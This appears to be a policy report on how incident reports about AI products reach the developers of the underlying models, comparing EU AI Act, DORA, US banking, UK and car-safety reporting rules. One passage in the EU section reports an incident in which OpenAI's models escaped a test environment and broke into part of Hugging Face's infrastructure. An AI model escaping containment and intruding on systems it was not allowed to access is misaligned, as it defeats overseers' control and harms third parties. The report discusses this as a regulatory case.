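As of early December 2026, the European Commission's guidance on reporting serious AI incidents still appears to be a draft. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out on 26 September. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November, particularly examples of overlap with other reporting rules. The Commission planned to finish the guidance during 2026, according to a notice republished by the European Office of Cyprus. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a list that Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, wrote after the Act's 2026 amendments, still describes the guidance as a draft.

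### The model channel is open and the product channel is not

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I.

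Article 73 kept its starting date of 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 has no systems to cover, so Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates when incident reporting begins.

Either date could apply to the triage device. Many medical devices fall under Annex I, but Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, and the Omnibus sets no separate date for a product that falls under both.

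The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on sale at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Further units of the same type are exempt while the design stays the same. The Omnibus does not settle whether an update to a rented model counts as a significant change to the design of the device that uses it. If it doesn't, a hospital could use an exempt device for years while the model inside it changed many times. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

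The rules for model developers already apply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI has also told the Office about a major incident in July, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes this disclosure and argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

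The Hugging Face case is a poor test of whether incident reports reach the model's developer, because OpenAI was running its own models in its own evaluation and did not depend on a customer to tell it about the incident.

### Provisions that could connect the channels

Companies and authorities also share information under several other provisions. None of these requires anyone to send an incident report to the model's developer, but some could lead the developer to find out about an incident.

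| Provision | Who tells whom | Duty or option | Is the model developer included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25(4) | Developer gives the product maker information and help under a written agreement | Duty | Yes, but as the party giving information |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer tells the product maker, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Duty | No |
| Article 73(11) | National authority tells the Commission | Duty | No |
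| Article 75(2) | National authority works with the AI Office on general-purpose systems that deployers can use for high-risk purposes | Duty if the authority suspects a breach | Only if it made the system |
| Article 75(2a) | National authority asks the AI Office to examine a system that the AI Office supervises | Option | Usually, because it or its group made the system |
| Article 75(3) | National authority asks the AI Office for information about a model | Option | Yes, if the AI Office has to ask it |
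| Article 89 | Product maker complains to the AI Office about a developer | Option | Yes, as the subject of the complaint |
| Article 90 | Independent experts alert the AI Office to a risk | Option | Yes, as the subject of the alert |

Article 25(4) creates the most direct link. The maker of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The exemption for free, open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so even the developer of an open model needs an agreement. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

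This gives a small device maker more leverage than a developer's standard terms would. The maker could ask for notice of updates, access to old versions and an engineer to contact after an incident. But the agreement exists to help the maker comply, so the Act does not require a clause obliging the maker to report failures to the developer.

For medical devices, a developer might also argue that the agreement need not cover help with investigating a death, because the investigation required by Article 73 follows a report under the AI Act, while deaths are reported under device law. The maker could answer by pointing to its other duties under the Act, such as monitoring the product and correcting faults. The Omnibus adds further uncertainty because it lets the Commission limit several requirements, including those in Article 25, for products whose own laws protect people equally well. The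 Commission has until August 2027 to decide where to do so.

Article 25 also covers customers that turn a general-purpose product into a high-risk one, such as a hospital that sets up an ordinary chatbot to triage patients. The hospital takes on the maker's duties, and the original maker must tell the hospital about the chatbot's known limitations and the ways it can fail, unless the maker had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Here too, the Act provides for warnings from the original maker but not for reports back to it.

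Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system's maker, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. According to Taylor Wessing, "immediately" means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, far less than the ten working days that American hospitals have. Deployers must also keep the logs they control, which may contain the exact input that an engineer needs.

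*The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes that reports go to the authority and the maker at the same time. This would prevent the maker from delaying or shaping what the authority hears. It would not help the developer of the underlying model, because "maker" here means the product's maker.

Article 73(11) requires national authorities to immediately notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office, of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 reach different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate them. Article 73(11) narrows this gap by sending product incidents to the same institution that receives model incidents, but the Act does not require the Commission to compare them or to inform the model's developer.

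It is also unclear whether paragraph 11 covers a death that the maker reported under device law. The words "any serious incident" seem broad enough, and the device regulator will often be the market surveillance authority under the AI Act too. On a narrower reading, the paragraph covers only incidents reported under Article 73. Paragraph 10 limits "the notification of serious incidents" involving medical devices without stating whose notification it means, so a hospital can't be sure whether the AI Act still requires it to inform the authority of a death. The final guidance could resolve both questions in a few sentences.

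Article 75(3), which the Omnibus left in place, allows a national authority to ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the general-purpose model inside. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, and it can compel the developer to provide the information. A developer that received such a demand would at least know that something had gone wrong. But the authority has to suspect the model and exhaust its other ways of getting the information before it can ask for help.

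Article 75(2) of the EU AI Act covers systems, such as a general chatbot, that a deployer could use directly for a high-risk purpose. If national authorities have good reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. The Omnibus also requires authorities to help the AI Office carry out inspections and use its other powers, but this help does not include routinely sending it incident reports.

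The remaining two routes are better suited to alleging infringements than to reporting ordinary faults. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has infringed the Act. A product maker that receives a bad update may have no infringement to allege, since the Act does not require a model to reproduce every "not". It may also hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

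Under Article 90, the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a risk across the EU. The panel does not have to prove that the developer broke a rule. It would be a sensible recipient for evidence that one model had failed in four products, but sector regulators have no duty to send it their reports.

*Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident but does not specifically require it to report what it found. This weakens several of these routes, because an authority could have a report of the harm without the later finding that the model caused it.

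During that investigation, Article 73 prohibits the maker from altering the system in a way that could affect the evidence until it has informed the authorities. The prohibition does not apply to the separate company that supplies the model. If that company has not heard about the incident, it might replace the faulty version in a scheduled update, and the maker's engineers would then be testing a model that no longer makes the mistake.

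### Direct reporting to the AI Office

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Makers of high-risk systems in this category will report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, under the same deadlines. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority where the maker or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the incident happened.

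Suppose a model developer sells its own recruitment tool, and a separate company builds a rival tool on the same model. If both tools reject qualified applicants because of the same fault, the developer reports to the AI Office and the separate company reports to a national authority. The direct route therefore covers incidents the developer already knows about because it made the product, but leaves out the separate company's reports, from which the developer could learn something new.

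The direct route also excludes critical infrastructure and certain systems used in finance, law enforcement and the courts. It excludes all products covered by Annex I too, including medical devices, so if a model developer sold its own triage device, reports about it would still go to national authorities.

The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the model. This is the one situation in which a product built on another company's model can come under the Office. The reporting duty still applies only to high-risk systems, so an ordinary shopping assistant on a large marketplace would not generate reports.

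In November 2025, the Commission's proposed Omnibus on data and cybersecurity included a single entry point where companies could file incident reports required by several existing cybersecurity and data protection laws. The separate Omnibus on AI does not create a single entry point for all incident reports. A shared website would reduce paperwork and could make reports from different sectors easier to compare. A model developer would receive a report only if the system's rules allowed or required it to be shared with them.

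### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code of Practice includes measures to find incidents that the developer can't see. Developers that sign it agree to look for serious incidents in sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to help product makers, users and others report incidents to the developer or the AI Office by telling them which channels are available. A separate commitment covers monitoring models after release.

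*Global AI Governance Overview* states that these outside parties "must" report. The Code can't impose this duty, because its commitments bind only the developers that sign it, not their customers. The Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" even for those who follow them. The Code therefore invites a hospital or product maker to report but doesn't require it. Any obligation has to come from the Act, sector law or a contract with the developer.

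Inviting reports can still be useful, because a device maker that wants a fault fixed has a reason to contact the developer, and a known address with a standard form makes that easier. An invitation will do less to persuade a maker that has already found a workaround. A developer could require reports in its supply agreement under Article 25(4), though the risk of liability might deter it from doing so.

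Once a signatory knows about an incident, the Code requires a much more informative report than many sector forms do. As *Global AI Governance Overview* lists them, the contents include:

- the dates, the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events and the model involved
- what the developer has done and what it recommends that the AI Office do
- an analysis of the root cause
- any related patterns that the developer has found in its monitoring.

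The developer has to keep the documentation for five years. A report of this kind would name the model, which the Commission's draft form for product makers may not do, and the request for patterns would prompt the developer to look for similar failures elsewhere. The official response to such a report is less certain. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act explicitly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but leaves intervention against a model to the Commission's discretion.

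### A death in the waiting room

Suppose a company starts selling the triage device in September 2028, after the postponed rules have taken effect. It rents the model from a developer that has signed the Code of Practice. On 2 October, a patient with chest pain tells the device, "The pain has not gone away." The model drops the "not", the device gives the patient a low priority, and the patient dies in the waiting room.

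The next day, a doctor notices that the device's summary contradicts what the patient told a nurse. Under Article 26(5), the hospital has to inform the device maker immediately, which under the draft guidance means by 4 October. The maker then has up to ten days to report the death to the national device regulator under EU medical device law. It doesn't file an AI Act report, because one death of this kind is not a large-scale breach of fundamental rights.

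The maker's engineers have to find the cause. If they settle for a workaround, as in the earlier example, they may close the case without contacting the model's developer, who would then have nothing to report to the AI Office. The device regulator might notify the Commission under Article 73(11) if it reads that paragraph broadly, but a notice that describes a triage device and a wrong summary might not identify the model.

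The outcome is different if the engineers test the patient's sentence on the model alone and find that it drops the "not". Their supply agreement gives them a contact at the developer, and they send the example on 20 October. The developer now knows that its model was involved in a death. Under the Code, it has until 30 October to report to the AI Office, giving the model's name and whatever it has learned about the cause.

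The developer finds the fault in its update and withdraws the update. This also fixes the other three products, although none of their makers has sent the developer a report.

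## Banking: incident reports and registers of technology suppliers

The AI Act does not require the bank in the example to report its chatbot's mistake, but another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), covers technology failures at financial firms. DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and many others. They must report serious incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers, which the medical device rules do not require. A supervisor who combined the reports with the registers could, in principle, find out which banks depend on the same model.

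### What banks report and when

DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. Firms have to report only major incidents, which are those with a high impact on systems that support critical or important functions. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) describes three stages:

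- an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it
- an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification
- a final report, including the root cause, within a month of the intermediate report.

A financial supervisor can therefore hear of an incident within a day, whereas the FDA may wait 44 days for the first report of an incident involving a medical device. The supervisor passes the details to the European Central Bank and the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets. These bodies can then alert supervisors in other countries. Nobody on this route has to inform the supplier whose technology failed.

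Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, more than 60% of them from banks. Failures at third parties caused 29%, though "third parties" here includes other financial firms and infrastructure providers as well as technology suppliers. The figures leave out about 15% of the year's incidents, for which no final report had arrived by early February 2026.

One failure can produce many reports, because each seriously affected firm has to report it separately. On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed in TARGET, the system that settles payments and securities trades between European banks, and parts of the system were down for about ten hours. The number of incident reports rose visibly that month. Supervisors could easily connect the reports, since the firms had all lost the same service on the same day. Failures caused by a model that occasionally leaves out the word "not"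 would be harder to connect, because they appear one at a time, at different banks and on different days.

### What the form records about the supplier

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) contains the reporting form. If an incident began at a supplier, the bank must give the supplier's name and identification code in its initial notification. The FDA's form has no such requirement. A later field in the EU form covers the affected hardware and software, including version information and the supplier's name "where available". A bank that knew which model its chatbot was using could enter the model identifier there.

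A bank is likely to name the supplier it deals with, such as the software company that rents it a chatbot, and may not know that the fault was in the model. Another field lists the other authorities the bank has informed. The choices include the police, the data protection authority and the national cybersecurity agency, so a bank that had contacted the AI Office would have to select "other".

If several firms have outsourced their incident reporting to the same supplier, the supplier may file one report about an incident that affected all of them. The firms must be in one country and under one supervisor, the supervisor must have permitted the arrangement, and the most significant banks are excluded. A chatbot company that reported for 20 small banks would see all 20 cases together, so it would be better placed than any of the banks to suspect that the model was at fault. DORA would still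 not require it to tell the model's developer.

### The register of suppliers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (European Commission, 2024) requires every financial firm to record its contracts for technology services in a standard set of linked tables. Each supplier has a rank, which is 1 for a company that contracts directly with the bank and higher for its subcontractors. If the bank rents its chatbot from a software company, which rents the model from a developer, the software company has rank 1 and the developer has rank 2.

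Standard company codes let a supervisor recognise the same supplier in different registers. Each code belongs to one legal entity, so a developer's Irish and American companies would have different codes. The instructions reproduced by Springlex (2024) solve this by also requiring firms to identify the supplier's ultimate parent company. The register also links each contract to the type of service and to the bank function that depends on it, such as handling payments.

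A bank must list all its direct suppliers, but only the subcontractors that "effectively underpin" services supporting a critical or important function. These include any subcontractor whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service. The Commission set this limit because chains of subcontractors can be long, and a bank would otherwise have to record companies that hardly affect it.

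### Joining the reports to the register

Suppose three banks report chatbot problems in the same month and name three different software companies. A supervisor looks up each company in the bank's register, follows the supply chain to the next rank and finds the same model developer in all three. The supervisor then searches every register for that developer and gets a list of other banks that may have the same fault. Within one sector, the supervisor would be making the comparison that nobody makes in the example of the four products.

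In a 2026 report, the European Supervisory Authorities propose linking the registers of technology suppliers more closely to incident reports, especially to identify incidents that begin at critical suppliers. Whether this would show that several banks use the same AI model depends on how each bank obtains the model.

| How the bank gets the model | What the register must contain | Does the developer appear? |
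|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | The developer at rank 1 | Yes |
| Through a software company, for a critical function | The software company, and the developer if it underpins the service | Probably |
| Through a software company, for a minor function | The software company | Not necessarily |
| Through a cloud platform, for a critical function | The platform, and any subcontractors that underpin the service | Doubtful |
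| Download of a model with open weights | Nothing, if there is no contract for the model | No |

The cloud platform is the hardest case. If a developer's offices closed for a week, the copy of its model on Amazon's computers would keep running, so a bank could reasonably conclude that the developer does not underpin the service. A bank that chose the platform for a particular model might conclude the opposite, because only the developer can repair that model. The register's rules are better suited to the risk that a supplier stops operating than to the risk that it supplies something faulty.

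Even if the register lists the developer, it need not list the model. A bank that switches from one of a developer's models to another under the same contract may not have to change its entry. Firms may add information they find useful for managing risk, so a bank could record the model's version voluntarily, but a supervisor could not rely on other banks to do the same.

The incident form also has no field for the contract's reference number, so a supervisor has to look for the supplier's name or code in the register. Microsoft might supply a bank with email, data storage and AI models under separate contracts. A match with Microsoft would not show which of these services failed, unless the bank described the service elsewhere in the report.

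Data quality also limits the analysis. Before using the 2025 reports, the European Supervisory Authorities had to remove stray characters and make the identifiers consistent. Some firms had entered dates where the form required sums of money. The authorities expect a new reporting tool with automated checks to reduce such errors.

### European oversight of critical suppliers

The European Supervisory Authorities also start with data from the registers when they decide which technology suppliers are critical to the EU's financial sector, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. On 18 November 2025, they designated 19 suppliers, which puts those companies under direct European oversight. The authorities consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it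 for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the list as a mixture of cloud, data centre and network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft belong to groups that also develop AI models, but they are on the list as suppliers of cloud services and other technology that banks already depended on.

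At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, which DORA allows them to request. There is no timetable. The gaps in the registers could also delay a designation, because a developer whose models reach banks mainly through cloud platforms will look less important than it is.

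One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier and can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. Its influence over American companies is less certain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

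DORA does not require the overseer to forward banks' incident reports to the supplier. The overseer's duties mostly concern information going from the supplier to banks, such as whether the supplier promptly tells them about its own incidents. If the overseer noticed a pattern in the banks' reports, it could question the supplier or make a recommendation based on that pattern, and the supplier would then learn at least part of what had happened. Professional secrecy rules limit how much of the reports the overseer could share.

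A bank's contract with its supplier offers a more dependable route. Under DORA, contracts for technology services must require the supplier to help with incidents involving its service, free or at a price agreed in advance. To get this help, the bank has to describe the problem to the supplier. The European Supervisory Authorities found that financial firms work with outside suppliers on safeguards after an incident, especially when the supplier caused it. But if the chatbot came from a software company, the request for help goes to that company, and the model's developer will hear of the problem only if the software company contacts it.

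### The American 36-hour rule

The United States has a simpler system. In 2021, three federal banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted a rule on computer-security incidents that requires two kinds of notice. Banks have had to comply since May 2022.

A company that provides certain services to banks must warn its affected customers as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted those services, or is reasonably likely to disrupt them, to a material degree for four hours or more. A bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred. Information therefore goes from the supplier to the bank to the regulator, and the rule does not require the bank or the regulator to tell the supplier anything.

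Having suppliers notify banks makes sense for an outage. A supplier whose service has stopped will usually know before its customers can explain the problem, and the banks need early warning so that they can switch to a backup. But when a model gives wrong answers, the bank may be the only party that knows. The supplier's duty to notify begins when the supplier itself determines that it has had an incident, so a developer that sees no sign of trouble in its logs has no incident to report.

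The bank's notice has no required form and does not have to name the supplier or the model. The regulators wanted to hear quickly about threats to a bank's operations, and a long questionnaire would have slowed banks down during a crisis. But the rule also does not require a later report on the cause, so regulators receive much less information for tracing a shared fault than DORA provides.

It is also unclear how far the rule extends up the supply chain. It covers suppliers whose services come under the Bank Service Company Act, a 1962 law that lists work such as bookkeeping and preparing statements. A company that runs a bank's customer service chatbot might qualify. A model developer that sells only to that company may have no duty to warn the bank.

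### Britain's critical third parties

The United Kingdom oversees critical suppliers in a similar way to the EU. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the supplier jointly.

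The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). They apply to particular companies within the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations. On 17 November the Treasury designated five more firms, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

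In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that many firms might come to depend on a small number of AI suppliers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see how AI would affect financial services, and urged the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. Designating the large cloud companies met part of this request.

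Later figures support the concern. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, broadly those that matter most to a firm (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure does not show how many of these systems share a model or how many use foundation models.

A reasonable argument against designating a model developer is that a bank may be able to switch to a competitor's model on the same cloud platform within a day. The developer would then be easier to replace than the platform, so the platform would be the better company to oversee, at least if the main danger is an outage. The argument is weaker for a faulty model, because a bank has no reason to switch until it notices the fault. A bank that has built and tested its prompts around one model may also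 find that another behaves differently.

Designation would let British regulators deal directly with a developer and ask it about a suspicious pattern in banks' reports. Under the regime, designated suppliers send their own incident reports to the regulators and to the firms that use the affected service. As in the EU, regulated firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In January 2026, the British and European authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, so supervisors in one jurisdiction could share a concern about a developer with those in the other.

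### Wrong answers without an outage

All these rules apply most clearly when a service stops, data leaks or an attacker breaks in. None of these happens when the bank's chatbot quickly and politely refuses a refund to somebody who is entitled to one.

Suppose 50,000 customers of a European bank use the chatbot to dispute payments over three weeks, and it reverses the meaning of 250 of their messages. The refused refunds average €150. Under the Commission's classification rules for DORA, an incident that affects a critical service is usually major if it meets at least two of six thresholds.

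| Measure | Main threshold | The chatbot's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, 100,000 clients or 10% of daily transactions | Not met: 250 clients, or 0.5% |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or two hours of downtime for a critical function | Met: three weeks, with no downtime |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients | Met if enough customers complain |
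| Geography | An effect in at least two member states | Depends on the bank |
| Data | A loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms the business | Arguable if the bank stores the reversed message |
| Cost | More than €100,000 | Not met: €37,500 in refunds |

The fault could therefore qualify as major because of its duration and the complaints. But the definition of an incident requires a compromise of the security of the bank's systems, and the bank would first have to accept that a wrong answer was one. The bank could argue that nobody had interfered with the system and that the service was available throughout. A supervisor could reply that the system damaged the integrity of the customer's data when it turned "did not" into "did".

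The bank would also have to notice that the refusals had something in common. Customers often dispute payments they did authorise, so 250 refusals over three weeks might look normal. Most major incidents in 2025 qualified because of their duration or downtime, or the number of clients and transactions affected. Only about 16% met the reputation threshold, which includes repeated complaints.

Small incidents can count together as one major incident if they recur within six months and have the same apparent cause. This would help when one bank kept finding reversed messages, but each firm counts only its own incidents. If the same update caused a minor problem at 30 banks, perhaps none of them would have to report it, and a supervisor would have no reports to match against the register.

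A discriminatory answer is even less likely to count. The model might misunderstand customers more often when they write in a second language, and the bank might therefore refuse more of their claims. This could break equality law without damaging any system or data, and the AI Act would not require a report either.

A bank that does file a report will find no category on the form for a wrong or biased answer. The types of incident are cybersecurity, process failure, system failure, external event, payment-related and "other". The detailed causes include slow software, incorrect settings and failures at third parties. One bank might classify the chatbot's error as a payment problem and another as a supplier's failure, so a search of one category would not find both reports.

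Similar decisions can also cause harm when every model works as intended. The European Central Bank has warned that similar investment decisions and outages could spread problems through the financial system, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. The bank recommends that firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and monitor their models more closely. Such maps could show connections that the registers omit, particularly if they included each model's name and version.

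Requiring banks to report every wrong answer would be impractical. A chatbot that held a million conversations a month and made a mistake in one out of 200 would produce 5,000 errors a month, more than the total number of major incidents that the EU's financial sector reported for 2025. A rule could instead require a report when the error rate rises sharply, as a device maker might report that its product has begun to miss more urgent cases. Banks would then have to measure how often their chatbots are wrong. Until they do, most of the evidence is in complaints from customers who know what they wrote.

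## Transport: tracing a faulty part back to its maker

American carmakers that recall a vehicle because of a bad part must name the company that made it, much as European banks must name the supplier when a technology failure begins outside the bank. European aviation rules go further by requiring airlines and repair firms to report dangerous faults to the aircraft's designer as well as to the authority. Car and aircraft suppliers sell the same part to competing companies, so a single fault can appear in products with different names.

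### What a recall report contains

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), known as Part 573, a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. The report describes the defect and lists the warranty claims, field reports and other information that led to the decision, with dates. If another company made the faulty component, the carmaker gives that company's name, address and telephone number. A carmaker that doesn't know who made the component names the company that sold it, so NHTSA can trace the component back one company at a time.

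Part 573 also covers tracing from a part's maker to its buyers. A company that reports a defect in its own equipment must name every manufacturer that bought the faulty component for new vehicles or equipment. If several carmakers installed it, the equipment maker reports on the component and each carmaker reports on its vehicles. For example, if a supplier sells the same headlight switch to four carmakers and finds that it sticks, it must name all four in its report to NHTSA, which can then check that each carmaker files its own.

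This process begins only after a company or NHTSA concludes that there is a defect. The report goes to NHTSA, not to the supplier, but the carmaker has good reason to call the supplier itself. Part 573 makes the carmaker responsible for defects in the parts it installed, so it will want the supplier to share the cost of the recall. A company that rents a language model on the developer's standard terms may have no claim on the developer for a share of its costs.

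It is doubtful whether a foundation model would appear in a recall report. Part 573 defines original equipment as equipment in or on the vehicle when the first buyer receives it. A model stored on the car's computer fits this definition reasonably well, but one that runs in a data centre and answers over a mobile connection fits badly, as does one the developer replaces after the sale. If the carmaker in the earlier example recalled its cars, it could name the software company that supplied the voice assistant and leave out the model.

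### Early-warning data

NHTSA also collects data that might reveal a defect before anyone has recognised it. According to the Center for Auto Safety's copy of *49 CFR Part 579*, which includes amendments up to 2015, the rules apply in full to companies that make at least 5,000 cars and other light vehicles a year. Every quarter, these companies report the deaths and injuries that people have blamed on a possible defect, and the number of property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and field reports they have received.

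Carmakers sort the figures by make, model, model year and type of component. Code 12 is for exterior lighting and code 14 is for air bags, but the reports have no field for the component's supplier. Five carmakers could each report a few incidents under code 14, and NHTSA could not tell from those reports that one company had made all the air bags. The supplier's own reports would add little, because makers of original equipment only have to report deaths.

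A complaint about dark headlights would count as exterior lighting, along with complaints about bulbs and wiring. A complaint that the voice assistant misunderstands commands might not count at all, because the assistant has no code and carmakers can leave uncoded components out of their complaint figures. Reports are also not due until 60 days after the quarter ends, so NHTSA may not hear about an incident that happens on 1 January until the end of May.

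### Takata's air bags

An air bag inflator is a metal canister of propellant that burns in a fraction of a second and fills the bag with gas. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate as the propellant. After years of heat and humidity, it could break down and burn too fast, bursting the canister and throwing metal fragments at people in the car.

| Date | What happened | Who had evidence of a problem |
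|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | An inflator burst in a Honda Accord in Alabama | Honda and Takata, which treated it as an anomaly |
| 2007 | Honda learned of three more ruptures | Honda and Takata |
| November 2008 | Honda recalled about 4,000 cars | NHTSA as well, through the recall |
| May 2009 | A ruptured inflator killed an 18-year-old driver in Oklahoma; Honda recalled more than 400,000 further cars that summer | The same three |
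| November 2009 to May 2010 | NHTSA questioned Honda and Takata about the recalls, then closed its inquiry | The same three |
| April 2013 | Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Mazda recalled about 3.4 million cars worldwide | Several carmakers |
| June 2014 | NHTSA began investigating ruptures in several brands in Florida and Puerto Rico | NHTSA, Takata and the carmakers |
| May 2015 | Takata declared its inflators defective in an estimated 34 million American vehicles | Everyone |

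The first recall across several brands came almost nine years after the rupture in Alabama, and Takata took another two years to accept that the defect was national. American recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Ruptured inflators have killed more than two dozen people in the United States.

No company or agency had all the evidence. Takata had the production records, the test results and the list of customers. Honda had most of the early injury claims, because it was Takata's largest customer and many of its older cars were in hot, humid states. The other carmakers had seen few or no ruptures and relied on Takata's tests. NHTSA had Honda's recall reports and the quarterly figures, but the figures were incomplete. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties, partly for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over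 11 years.

Takata's explanations also kept the recalls small. The company first blamed mistakes in making particular batches of propellant, so Honda recalled the cars that contained those batches. When inflators burst in other cars, Takata found more bad batches and Honda recalled more cars. Other carmakers had little reason to worry about a batch fault, but propellant that decayed with age was a risk for every carmaker that had bought it. A model developer could make the same mistake by withdrawing one faulty update when the cause was training data used in every version.

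The Takata case shows the risk of relying only on reports to the manufacturer. Honda told Takata about the 2004 rupture, so the report reached the company that could have repaired the fault. But Takata had a financial interest in a harmless explanation, and nobody outside the company could check its tests. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data and agreed to pay $1 billion. If another body had compared ruptures across brands and tested the inflators itself, it would not have had to rely on Takata's account.

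In Takata's defence, a handful of ruptures among tens of millions of inflators is weak evidence of a defect, and it took several teams of engineers to establish the age-related fault. Takata's dishonesty prolonged the search, but even an honest supplier might have needed years. Once investigators knew the cause, carmakers could use records of which inflator was in which car to find the vehicles and write to their owners.

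### Crash reports for automated driving

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving directly to it. It did so because early-warning reports do not identify cars with this technology and arrive too late for a prompt investigation, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The current version of the order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed together while a human driver pays attention, and automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions.

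A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it, and if:

- somebody died or went to hospital
- the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag opened
- a vehicle needed towing, if the car had an automated driving system.

Companies include less serious crashes involving automated driving systems in monthly reports. They must report an alleged crash even if they have not confirmed the facts. This helps NHTSA investigate while the evidence is fresh, though the first report may be wrong.

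The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, robotaxi companies such as Waymo, and suppliers such as Nvidia, Mobileye, Bosch and Wayve. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the 2025 list. The order defines vehicle equipment to include software used to control a vehicle, and defines manufacturers to include companies that develop such equipment. The developer of a foundation model that steered a car could therefore count as a manufacturer, but it would have no duty to report until NHTSA named it.

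Before the 2025 amendment, a carmaker and its software supplier might both have had to report the same crash. The carmakers' association, Auto Innovators (2021), objected that suppliers' parts are in many companies' vehicles and that suppliers' reports would duplicate carmakers' reports. NHTSA eventually agreed that duplicates had little value and sometimes caused confusion. Only one company now has to report each crash, unless another has materially different information.

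This is sensible if the aim is to count crashes and decide which to investigate. But it loses information that would help trace a shared component, because a supplier that reported every crash would have built up a record covering all its customers. Each company, including a supplier, that knows of a crash involving its equipment must still either report it or make sure that another appropriate company has done so.

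### How the crash form describes software

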